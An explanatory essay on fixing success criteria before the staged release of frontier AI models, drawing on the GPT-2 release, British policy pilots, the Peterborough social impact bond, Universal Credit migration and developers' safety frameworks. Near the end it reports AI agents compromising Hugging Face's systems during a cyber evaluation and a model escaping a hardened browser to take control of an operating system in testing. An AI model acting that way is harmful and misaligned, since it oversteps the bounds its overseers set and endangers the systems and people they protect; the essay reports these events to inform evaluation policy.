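# Fixing success criteria before the staged deployment of frontier AI systems

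## Limited releases and policy pilots

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write, program, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. Companies that build such systems often use staged deployment, in which they release a new system to a small group, watch what happens, and then release it to successively larger groups, deciding before each step whether to go ahead. Policy pilots are an older, similar practice in government, in which officials run a public programme on a small scale before deciding whether to run it widely. In both cases, someone has to decide what results the small version must produce before it is expanded.

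### The stages of release

Deployment begins inside the company, when employees start using a new model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects slightly different definitions of this stage. Meta's covers only models that its own personnel can use, while another allows for a few outside experts. Employees can use the models for coding, AI research and generating training data for later models, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). Outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than on public release, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack internal rules for such decisions.

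Outside specialists usually test the model next, looking for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen developers on what they disclose and found that only some let third parties assess a model before deployment.

In a limited release, only selected users or a small share of users have access to the system. Recent examples are the 2026 releases of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Because these users apply the system to their own work, a limited release can provide evidence about its effects that a laboratory test cannot. The last stage is general availability, when any customer may use the system. Companies sometimes skip a stage, and they never release some models externally.

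### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published *Better language models and their implications* and released only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the first announcement gave 117 million). It withheld the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, such as fake news articles, impersonations and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be the wrong one, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

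OpenAI at first withheld the full model, but in May it switched to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions, MIT Technology Review reported. That month it published a version with 355 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with partners in AI and security research. OpenAI said the pauses between releases would give people time to assess the models, discuss what they meant for society and evaluate the effects of each release. It also listed the factors it had weighed, without attaching a figure to any of them: how easily users could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would replicate the work, signs of use in the wild, demand for good purposes, and the views of experts.

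The 774-million-parameter version followed in August. By then four research organisations were studying the models. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might misuse the model. The University of Oregon examined bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned, or trained further on specialised material. OpenAI now planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind.

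OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model on 5 November. In its announcement, the company said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, that people found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and that publication would help researchers build detectors. It also wanted to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release. However, the Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had also written in August that a working detector would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. In November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which it conceded was too low to rely on alone.

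The decision may well have been right. More than five groups had already told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had since released larger models. But readers of the February and May announcements could not have worked out which results would have led OpenAI to withhold the full model.

### The terms, with GPT-2 as the example

An *outcome measure* is the quantity people use to judge what a pilot or limited release did. One example is the Cornell team's credibility score, for which people rated GPT-2's text out of ten. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The score is also a *proxy measure*, which researchers use in place of the outcome that matters because it is available sooner or is easier to measure. OpenAI was worried about real-world deception, and a survey gives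 only indirect evidence of that.

A *comparator* is what a result is compared with, such as a control group or the previous model. OpenAI compared the full model with the 774-million-parameter version and called the 0.19-point rise marginal. The rise is 0.84 points when the full model is compared with the version OpenAI had released in May.

A *success criterion* states what an outcome measure must show for expansion to go ahead. Suppose OpenAI had written at the start that it would release each version only if credibility rose by no more than 0.3 points (an invented figure) over the previous one. That 0.3 would be a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest worsening against the comparator that the developer will accept. Higher credibility counts as worse here because it means more convincing fakes. The full model would pass against the 774-million version, but that version scored 0.65 points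 above its own predecessor and would have failed. Without its release, the full model could not have been judged against such a favorable comparator.

A *readiness criterion* is a condition on the organisation rather than on the system's effects, such as having enough staff to investigate reports of misuse before access widens. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. A *stopping rule* specifies in advance a result that will end the rollout early or reverse it. *Pre-specification* means recording the measures, thresholds and analysis before anyone knows the results, and an *amendment* is a later change to a criterion, dated and explained.

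### What pilots are for

British governments ran so many pilots after 1997 that the Cabinet Office commissioned a review of them. Its chairman, the social researcher Roger Jowell, found well over a hundred from about five years. In *Trying It Out*, Jowell (2003) wanted to reserve the word "pilot" for rigorous early evaluation of a policy before its national roll-out, while the evidence can still change the policy. An impact pilot measures a policy's effects, preferably against a group that does not receive it, and a process pilot explores how best to deliver the policy. Jowell asked officials to declare in advance which kind they were running, and told them not to run one if the policy was already "cast in stone". The labels were used loosely, and one minister recalled being free to pick whichever appealed most. Departments called some schemes pilots although the policy was already fixed,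 and gave names like "trailblazer" or "pathfinder" to others that they had designed as neutral trials.

Stefanie Ettelt, Nicholas Mays and Pauline Allen later studied three large pilot programmes in English health and social care, using policy documents and 31 interviews. In *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences* (2015), they distinguished four purposes. An experiment tests whether a policy works, on the assumption that nobody yet knows. A pilot for learning finds out how to run the policy. A demonstration shows off the most capable places so that others will follow them. Early implementation starts the national roll-out in a few areas. All three programmes had several purposes at once.

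The Individual Budgets pilots show how quickly a pilot's purpose can shift. Thirteen councils offered people in social care a budget to buy their own services, and researchers randomly assigned participants to a budget or to the usual services. In October 2006, less than a year into the programme, a new minister announced that individual budgets would become national policy. Council staff then had to explain to the control group why they were still withholding the budgets. The evaluators' draft findings showed budgets to be less cost-effective and harder to run than officials had expected. Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015) report in *Policy experiments* that one reply, when the evaluators presented these findings, was "I just refuse to believe it".

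Success criteria suit experiments because whoever runs one has already admitted to not knowing the answer, and can easily say which answer would count as failure. A pilot for learning may not have anything stable to measure yet. When the Individual Budgets pilots began, councils had no established way of working out how much money each person should get, so a readiness criterion would have made more sense at that point than a target for quality of life. In a demonstration, a criterion is mostly a liability, because the sponsor wants other people to adopt the policy and missing a published target would give opponents their best argument. Leaving success vague also lets partners who want different things from a pilot all sign up to it.

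The officials who were using these pilots to persuade others still asked for measurement. Treasury analysts pressed for robust evidence on effectiveness and cost, and health officials wanted a randomised trial of telehealth partly because they thought it would win over sceptical clinicians. But the officials had not accepted that a bad result should change the policy. They may also have had a different kind of success in mind. ANZSOG's *Judging success in policy pilots* (2022) describes a framework that separates programme success, meaning that a policy achieves its goals, from political success, meaning that its sponsors gain by it. A pilot can succeed politically without achieving its goals.

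GPT-2's release had mixed purposes too. The partners' studies were tests, but OpenAI also wanted to give other developers a complete test case, which was a reason to finish the release whatever the studies found.

### Campbell's trapped administrators

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had explained this behaviour decades earlier in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969). He observed that politicians advocate reforms as though success were certain. Most reforms achieve less than that because social problems are hard to solve, so an honest measurement will probably show a shortfall and count against whoever made the promise. A sensible administrator in that position keeps the evidence vague. Campbell used the term "trapped administrators" for people so committed to a reform in advance that they cannot risk an honest evaluation of it.

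Campbell ironically advised officials who needed a program to look successful to collect testimonials from grateful recipients. He also suggested comparing people who completed a training course with people who dropped out, so that the course would get credit for the diligence of those who stayed. A developer that judges a limited release by the praise of its hand-picked partners is following the first suggestion. Even sincere officials can fool themselves. After a record year for road deaths, Connecticut cracked down on speeding, and deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956. The governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. Campbell thought it had done some good, but pointed out that an exceptionally bad year tends to be followed by a better one regardless of policy.

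He proposed that officials commit themselves to solving the problem and not to one solution. They would try Policy A for five years and, if nothing had improved significantly, move to Policy B. The failure of Policy A would then no longer threaten anyone's job. He also proposed "staged innovation". Because a reform can rarely reach every place at once, officials could draw lots for who goes first and use those still waiting as the control group. A developer with a queue of customers could do the same.

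Ettelt and colleagues concluded that their cases supported Campbell's argument. Three programmes from one department are limited evidence, although the department helped choose them and presumably did not pick its worst. A case in Jowell's review may also support the argument. Earnings Top-Up, a benefit for low-paid workers without children, was piloted for several years from 1996 but never became national policy. The government had changed in the meantime, and the new ministers, who had made no commitment to the benefit, preferred other measures.

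OpenAI's position in February 2019 was close to the one Campbell recommended, since the company had said openly that it might be wrong. A firm that has announced a launch date and signed up customers is much closer to Campbell's "trapped" administrator, who needs the results to be favorable.

### Where the comparison is weak

A government can end a pilot by stopping the benefit or closing the service, but a developer may not be able to withdraw a model. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up the model) later. Someone leaked them twelve days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer, so the leak began the next stage without a decision by Stability AI. Rivals can also build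 an equivalent model, as they did with GPT-2.

Policy pilots face few determined adversaries. People adapt to a new benefit, and some cheat, but hardly anyone studies a council's programme to find ways of using it to cause harm. Some people do study AI systems for that purpose, and they learn from what developers publish. OpenAI acknowledged that releasing its detector would help adversaries evade it. Seeing little misuse during a limited release is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low, because the people most likely to cause harm may have had no access or may have been waiting for a wider release.

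Time is another difficulty. Earnings Top-Up ran for four years with two fixed rates of benefit. Developers can replace a model within weeks, whereas *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. By the time a good result arrives, the version that was studied may have been replaced. The difference is one of degree, because conditions can also change during a policy pilot. The new national minimum wage, for example, lifted some young workers' pay above the limit for Earnings Top-Up while the evaluators were still studying the scheme.

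Finally, some harms from a limited release cannot be undone. Policy pilots can hurt people too, but the damage mostly stays among the participants, and officials can often compensate them. A model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers harms patients who never took part in the release and do not appear in its data. A favourable average over the users does not account for these patients, and a stopping rule triggered by such a case cannot protect the first victims. For harms of this kind, the developer needs evidence from more closely controlled testing before the limited release begins.

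## What a success criterion must state

The hypothetical rule for GPT-2, which allowed credibility to rise by at most 0.3 points from one version to the next, has an outcome measure, a comparator and a threshold. Two people could still apply it to the same survey and reach opposite conclusions. One might count every reader and the other only readers who follow the news. If a small survey measured a rise of 0.25 points, one might pass the model while the other objected that the true rise could easily be 0.4. Even if they agreed that the model had failed, they could disagree about whether to delay the release, cancel it or reconsider.

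A complete success criterion settles such questions before the results arrive. It states the outcome measure, the population, the comparator, the threshold, the time horizon, the treatment of uncertainty, the decision that follows, and who makes that decision.

### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Sponsors who have not named an outcome measure can choose one after seeing the results, and in a sizeable programme some measure will usually have improved. If they have not fixed the population, they can drop the participants who did badly, as Campbell ironically advised for judging a training course.

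Without a comparator, evaluators cannot separate a programme's effect from what would have happened anyway, as with the fall in Connecticut's road deaths after an exceptionally bad year. Without a threshold, almost any result can pass, because supporters will call a small gain promising and a small loss acceptable. A criterion also needs a time horizon, because effects arrive at different speeds. A training scheme often lowers people's earnings while they are on the course and raises them later, so an official who can choose when to measure earnings can make the scheme look like a failure or a success.

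Every pilot measures its effect with some error, so someone has to bear the risk of a mistake. A small pilot that shows no clear sign of harm passes if the rule is to expand unless the data prove harm, and it would have been even more likely to pass with fewer participants. It fails if the rule is to expand only when the data rule out serious harm.

The last two parts connect the measurement to an action. The Individual Budgets pilots had no such link, so the minister could announce national expansion before the findings arrived. If a criterion names no decision-maker, the decision usually falls to whoever runs the programme, who often has the most to lose from a bad result.

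### The Peterborough bond

The British government wrote a nearly complete criterion for a prison pilot in 2010, largely because payments to investors depended on it. The pilot used a social impact bond, in which private investors pay for a social programme in advance and the government repays them, with a return, only if the programme achieves a stated result. Investors committed about £5 million, although the pilot did not use all of it. The money funded the One Service, which offered practical help to men leaving Peterborough prison after sentences of less than a year. The probation service did not supervise such men at the time. *Lessons learned from the planning and early implementation of the Social Impact Bond* (Disley, Rubin and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with 22 people who had worked on the scheme, and describes the terms that the Ministry of Justice agreed with Social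 Finance, the non-profit that raised the money.

| Part | Terms at Peterborough |
|---|---|
| Outcome measure | Average number of reconviction events per man; several offences dealt with at one court hearing count as one event |
| Population | All men aged 18 or over leaving the prison after a sentence of under a year, in three cohorts of about 1,000, whether or not they use the service |
| Comparator | Up to ten similar men for each Peterborough man, released from other prisons in the same period |
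| Threshold | 10% fewer events in a single cohort, or 7.5% fewer overall |
| Time horizon | Offences in the 12 months after release, with six more months for the courts to convict |
| Uncertainty | Thresholds high enough that chance alone would be an unlikely explanation |
| Decision | Pay investors a fixed sum for each reconviction avoided, up to a cap, or pay nothing |
| Who decides | Independent assessors calculate the result, and the contract determines the payment |

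Several of these terms are there because people could game a simpler criterion. If the ministry had counted only the men who used the service, staff could have concentrated on the most willing, so a regional manager in the prison and probation service insisted on including everyone. A yes-or-no measure of reconviction would have given staff a reason to favour men who were unlikely to reoffend and to lose interest in anyone already reconvicted. Reconviction is only a proxy for reoffending, since many offences never reach a court, but the police already recorded it and the ministry had data on what it cost.

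The comparator was the weakest part. The assessors used propensity score matching. They estimated from each man's age, criminal record and other details how likely he was to have left Peterborough rather than another prison, then matched every Peterborough man with others who had similar scores. The ministry had considered a randomised trial, but one official said there was no appetite for turning away eligible men to form a control group. Jolliffe and Hedderman (2014) acknowledged in *Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, the assessors' report on the first cohort, that matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences. When the matching was tested on men released two years before the One Service began, the Peterborough group averaged 1.64 reconviction events and the matched group 1.71. The service could not have caused this gap of about 4%. It may have been chance, but it was more than half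 of the 7.5% reduction that would later trigger a payment.

For the first cohort, the assessors compared 936 Peterborough men with 9,360 others and found 8.39% fewer reconviction events, which was too few for an early payment. The second cohort's reduction, 9.74%, also narrowly missed an early payment, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough*. Over both cohorts the reduction was 9.0%, so the investors received a payment. The 17 investors got their capital back with a return of just over 3% a year, according to *Peterborough Social Impact Bond shown to cut reoffending and make investor returns*, published by the Barrow Cadbury Trust, which was one of the investors.

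Even under this contract, the ministry and Social Finance disagreed about which men belonged in the first cohort, and it took 11 months to agree the sample and obtain the data. A later review changed the population for the second cohort. Under the original definition, a man who left another prison, offended again and served his next short sentence at Peterborough counted as a Peterborough man. Such men tend to have high reconviction rates and could easily shift the average of a group of only about 1,000. Without using the second cohort's reconviction data, the reviewers recommended classing each man by the first prison he left during the period.

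*HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond* (Dorsett, 2017) compared the two definitions using a slightly different set of comparison prisons from the official analysis. The second cohort's reduction was 6.7% under the old definition and 12.7% under the new one. Changing the definition moved the result from missing both thresholds to passing both, although the difference between the two figures was within the range of chance.

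The estimates were very imprecise. Dorsett's interval for the first cohort ranged from a reduction of about 17% to an increase of 3%. When he and a colleague tried to reproduce the official figure of 8.4%, they got 2.6%, which could also have been due to chance. A fixed threshold doesn't account for this uncertainty. If 2.6% had replaced 8.4%, the average with the second cohort's 9.7% would have been roughly 6%, and the investors would have received nothing. The overall threshold of 7.5% had also lost its statistical basis, because analysts had calculated it for 3,000 men and the final result covered only about 2,000.

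The pilot produced no third result because national policy changed while it was running. From 2013, the ministry reformed probation under a programme called Transforming Rehabilitation, which introduced compulsory supervision for people leaving prison after short sentences and its own form of payment by results. *The payment by results Social Impact Bond pilot at HMP Peterborough* (Disley, Giacomantonio and colleagues, 2015) explains that the ministry paid for the third cohort's support with an ordinary fee from July 2014 to avoid giving the same men two services. Russell Webster (2017) pointed out that the reform also removed the control group, since men leaving other prisons would now receive help too. The first cohort's result came out in August 2014, when the national reform was already under way.

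The criterion could not have prevented this, because it governed only a payment. The ministry was not obliged to expand the One Service if the result was good, or to hold back a national programme if there was no result. The pilot also could not show whether a social impact bond works better than an ordinary grant, although the ministry had wanted to test payment by results. Pioneers Post's *Peterborough social impact bond investors see 3% interest* (2017) quotes the ministry's final evaluation, which explained that no other site ran a similar service with different funding.

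### The limit of 10,000 awards

Universal Credit is a monthly payment that replaces six older British benefits. After opening it to new claimants, the Department for Work and Pensions still had to move people off the old benefits, a process it called managed migration. The department would send each household a notice giving it at least three months to claim Universal Credit, and would end the old benefits of those who did not claim. The obvious danger was that people entitled to support would miss the deadline and lose their income.

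In *The Draft Universal Credit (Managed Migration) Regulations 2018* (2018), the Social Security Advisory Committee, an official body that scrutinises benefit rules, asked the department to define good operational readiness publicly before it began testing. The department accepted this in principle but said it would agree its success criteria "once the testing is complete", and expected to set them in 2020.

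The Work and Pensions Committee, a group of MPs, made similar demands in January and May 2019. If the department would not set tests before the pilot, the MPs wanted it at least to use the pilot to measure whether payments arrived on time, how satisfied claimants were and how many dropped out. The department committed to none of these measures. It pointed to ten tests of readiness and to questions the pilot would help answer, such as whether the department had enough trained staff. Frank Field, the committee's chair, objected that the tests had to concern what happened to claimants, not whether staff were trained and computers worked. Civil Service World's *DWP has 'wilfully missed the point' of Universal Credit tests, MPs say* reported the exchange.

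Field was separating readiness criteria from success criteria. A decision to expand needs both, because either kind can be met without the other. A department can train all its staff and still find that a third of claimants miss the deadline. A small trial can also go well under conditions that will not last. When migration resumed in 2022, a dozen case managers looked after the first 500 claimants. Moving all of the roughly 1.7 million remaining households at once with the same ratio would have required about 41,000 case managers. A good result from those 500 would have been weak evidence about a service with far fewer staff per claimant.

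The minister responsible, Amber Rudd, offered a different safeguard. In January 2019 she said she would seek powers to move only 10,000 people, and return to Parliament for the legislation needed to move the rest. That March, Rudd (2019) told MPs that the pilot would start in Harrogate, North Yorkshire, that the department would report its findings to Parliament, and that it did not intend to stop anyone's benefit during the pilot.

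*The Universal Credit (Managed Migration Pilot and Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations 2019* (2019) required the minister to stop issuing notices once the department had made 10,000 awards of Universal Credit to people who had received one. This limit was looser than it sounded, because it did not count people who received a notice, failed to claim and lost their old benefits. If half of the recipients had failed to claim, the department could have sent 20,000 notices. Rudd promised Parliament a decision at a set point, but did not say what result should persuade MPs either way.

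The pilot never tested the limit. Inside Housing (2020) reported that it began in July 2019 and had 69 cases by Christmas. The department said it had kept the numbers low to study claimants' experiences thoroughly. It suspended the pilot in March 2020, when the pandemic began, and restarted it in Bolton and Medway in May 2022. On 25 July 2022 the government revoked the limit in the 2019 Regulations.

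The Department for Work and Pensions gave its reasons in *The Universal Credit (Transitional Provisions) Amendment Regulations 2022* (2022). It said the limit no longer suited the way it wanted to "test and learn", which was now to work in small batches and adjust the service after each one. It also argued that the programme's board, senior officials, ministers and the Work and Pensions Committee already provided enough oversight. The Social Security Advisory Committee supported the migration itself, but was not convinced that these arrangements could replace a return to Parliament. The department formally noted the committee's recommendations and went ahead.

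### The programme board's list

After July 2022, the main written conditions for expansion were in monthly papers to the programme board, which advised the senior official in charge. Will Garner, an official, wrote the papers of 6 September and 18 October. *Scaling Universal Credit Managed Migration Entry Criteria update* (Garner, 2022) grouped the conditions under five headings: the maturity of the service, its stability, the effects on staff and partner organisations, security, and affordability. Garner asked the board only to note the status of the conditions.

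The first heading includes three conditions that sound like outcomes for claimants. The programme must be able to identify the right people to move, but Garner gave no acceptable rate of error. Claimants must be able to claim on time, but the evidence required is that officials "understand and can monitor response rates", which they could do whether the rate was 40% or 90%. Claimants must also receive the right amount, including a top-up that protects them from losing money when they move. Officials have to calculate the top-up "to a known level of quality", which, read literally, would allow half the calculations to be wrong as long as officials knew the error rate.

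The other conditions under the heading are about staff and processes. One is that the programme can end people's old benefits when they miss the deadline. There is no limit on how often it may do so.

Under stability, the existing Universal Credit service has to keep "acceptable service levels" for prompt and accurate payment as more people join. This is the closest entry to a success criterion on the list, but Garner did not say what would be acceptable. Officials must also be able to slow the migration if service gets worse, which is a stopping rule with no stated trigger. Under security, they must be able to compare fraud and error among migrated claims with the usual rate for Universal Credit, but the list sets no margin for the difference. Most of the remaining lines concern consultation, guidance, budgets and monitoring. In September, eleven entries had no update, including the review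 of equality impacts and the use of claimants' experiences to improve the service.

The papers use colour ratings instead of thresholds. All the service maturity conditions were amber in both months, which meant that success looked feasible despite significant problems. Garner wrote that the programme would keep revising and expanding the criteria as it found new issues and risks.

The results appeared beside the conditions as evidence. In September, 68% of claimants had applied by the deadline and 77% had made contact. The rate was lower among people who received only tax credits, one of the old benefits. The board had decided in July to concentrate on tax credit claimants in 2023, so the programme was preparing to expand among a group with a worse response rate. It also had not tested the process on anyone in a couple, because it had not yet designed the process for couples.

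Garner's October paper no longer included the 68%. It described the response rate as "positive and encouraging" and gave only totals. The programme had notified more than 1,860 people and more than 975 had claimed, or about 52%, although some of the others still had time left. The heading of the list no longer included the word "draft". In September Garner had expected the complete readiness assessment as the testing phase progressed, but he now expected it as the programme moved through testing and into the scaling phase, before volumes rose.

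The October paper also reported that 57 people who had not claimed had lost their old benefits, and that seven others had applied within a month of the deadline and had their claims backdated. The figure of 57 is hard to judge without a stated population. It is about 3% of everyone notified, but 11% of the first 500 if all 57 came from that group. Some may have chosen not to claim, and others may have needed the money but failed to complete the form. Garner did not say how many were in each position, or what they lived on afterwards. He reported that staff were asking non-claimants about their reasons and arranging home visits for people who needed extra support.

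Problems for some claimants continued as the migration grew. In March 2026 NAWRA, an association of welfare rights advisers, wrote to the Work and Pensions Committee with serious concerns about vulnerable people, based on cases its members had supplied (*UC managed migration and vulnerable claimants*, 2026). Individual cases can show how a move goes wrong, but finding out how often this happens requires following everyone who received a notice.

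### For and against a flexible list

Before it removed the limit, the department could reasonably argue for criteria that change. Specialists in large software projects told the Social Security Advisory Committee that numerical targets with fixed dates can distract a team from learning, especially early on. A team that must hit a number may avoid the tests most likely to reveal failures. For example, a team with a target for claims by the deadline would meet it fastest by notifying single people who are comfortable online and leaving the difficult households until later.

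The list also included problems that a specification written in 2018 would probably have missed. The process for people who did not claim turned out to be one of the hardest parts to design, and it was slowing further tests. In October the programme decided to stabilise the service and simplify its processes before scaling up. Officials can evidently stop a programme without a numerical rule when they want to. The committee heard that in 2016 the department had paused part of the Universal Credit roll-out because more claimants than expected needed a check on whether they lived permanently in the country.

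They may not want to, though, and this is the main argument against relying on such a list. The government had committed to finishing the migration by the end of 2024, which put its officials close to the position of Campbell's trapped administrators. They chose the criteria, could revise them and rated their own progress, which the committee called "setting and marking its own homework". The board could not order a pause, and the public would not see its minutes for two years. The committee also found that the programme had no defined criteria for the steepest increase in numbers, which the committee considered by far the riskiest step.

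The arguments for flexibility are convincing for readiness criteria, because nobody could have known in 2018 which data links or staff instructions would cause trouble. They are much weaker for criteria about the worst outcomes. The department did not need a pilot to know that ending the income of people entitled to support would be a failure, and MPs had asked it in 2019 to measure dropout. It could have fixed that measure and the population it covered at the start, used the first 500 cases to choose a threshold, and recorded the threshold before sending the next batch of notices.

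Such a criterion could have read as follows (the figures are invented). Six months after the department sends its notices, the share of all notified households, including couples, that have lost support they are entitled to must be no more than two percentage points higher than in similar areas still waiting. The whole 95% confidence interval for the difference must lie below that limit. If it does not, the department opens no new areas, and the programme board has the power to enforce the pause.

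The department could have used that rule alongside the flexible list without interfering with it. Measuring the outcome would have taken some work, because the department would have had to find out whether people who never claimed Universal Credit were entitled to it. Its staff had already begun contacting those people by September 2022.

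## How AI developers now decide to widen a release

Large AI developers already write some rules before they see a model's results. They publish them in safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and describe what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. The frameworks mostly govern whether a company may release a model, and contain little about what results a limited release must produce before more people get access.

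### From threshold to release

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the steps common to the industry body's member companies. A developer identifies the severe risks its models might create, sets capability thresholds for those risks, and tests whether a model has reached any of the thresholds. If it has, and could enable serious harm without further protection, the developer adds safeguards. Someone at the company then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

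Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) sets a cyber threshold, which a model reaches when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google also sets an alert threshold to flag models that may reach the full threshold before their next assessment. Staff then examine the flagged model more closely and draw up a response, which might include training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use or verifying who its users are. They test how easily people can get around these safeguards and estimate the risk that remains. For a model at the full threshold, they also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for its intended use. Google may release the model only after what it calls "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk.

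Google's framework has no figure for acceptable risk. Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have misused similar models, and what other companies' public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google thinks its own release probably adds little risk. That is reasonable for a single decision, but it means one company's careless release can make the next company's release easier to justify.

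OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The company then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company has revised eight times since 2023, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do. One of its four thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises to maintain protections such as classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers. It recommends a more demanding standard for the industry, under which each developer would make a "strong argument" that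 its users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. None of the four thresholds specifically covers cyberattacks, although the danger of such attacks was one reason Anthropic restricted its Mythos models.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that must explain whether its models' benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment may go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it.

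### A safeguard or a test

A capability threshold describes the model, whose capabilities stay the same when a release grows from fifty organisations to fifty million people. The risk does change, and Google allows for this by treating a small, private deployment as less dangerous than a public one. It may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers if the governance function accepts the risk.

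Here the limited release is a safeguard because it keeps the model away from most people. A pilot is also supposed to produce evidence. Google may revise a safety case after incidents or other findings from a model's use, but its framework does not specify what to measure during a limited release or which result would permit the next stage. Google decides whether a later version needs a new capability assessment based on whether its abilities have materially increased. Releasing the same version to more people would presumably require a new judgement of the remaining risk, but the framework gives no separate test for that step.

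The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes slightly closer. The European Commission published it in July 2025, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories must define criteria for accepting each serious risk, normally as tiers of risk that "are measurable", and apply them with a safety margin. They may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. One of the code's example safeguards is "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring". This connects wider access to evidence from real use, as a success criterion would, but it is only an example, so a company can comply without staging its release. A company that does stage its release still has to choose which monitoring results matter.

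In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to about a third, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set quantitative risk tolerances, such as the highest acceptable yearly probability of a given harm.

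The percentages deserve some caution because they depend on which criteria the researchers chose, how they weighted them and how generously they read each document. The researchers also scored companies' written frameworks, not their practices, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. Anthropic and Google have since replaced the framework versions in the study.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable

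In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to participants in a programme for securing important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits for their work.

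This purpose did not require a test for deciding when to widen access. The programme would succeed if the partners repaired a great deal of software, even if no one learned how the public would use the model. Anthropic promised to share what it learned from the partners' work, but its description of the project includes no result that would lead to a general release.

The company planned to try new safeguards first on a weaker model, where a failure would do less harm, and to use them later on models as capable as Mythos. This order was sensible, but the plan left open how well the safeguards had to perform on the weaker model. Success there would also have been imperfect evidence that they would work on a stronger one, because attackers have less to gain from defeating the safeguards on a less capable model.

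According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company has since extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for Mythos through verification programmes, although US export controls temporarily interrupted access. For everyone else, Anthropic developed Claude Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model.

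Anthropic therefore had to decide that Fable's safeguards were good enough, not that Mythos itself was safe for the public. The Glasswing partners could show how useful Mythos was for defence and how dangerous its abilities might be. But they were vetted organisations doing defensive work, so Anthropic could learn little from their experience about whether unvetted users would get around Fable's safeguards.

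### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this threshold if it can find zero-day flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

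OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Astra scored 100%. The company was concerned that the model had seen the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. It is debatable whether this shows an ability to attack "many" critical systems, but OpenAI took the cautious view that it does.

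A framework without numerical release criteria can still slow a company down. The classification led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after other AI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an earlier cyber evaluation. It restarted one large training run only on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements.

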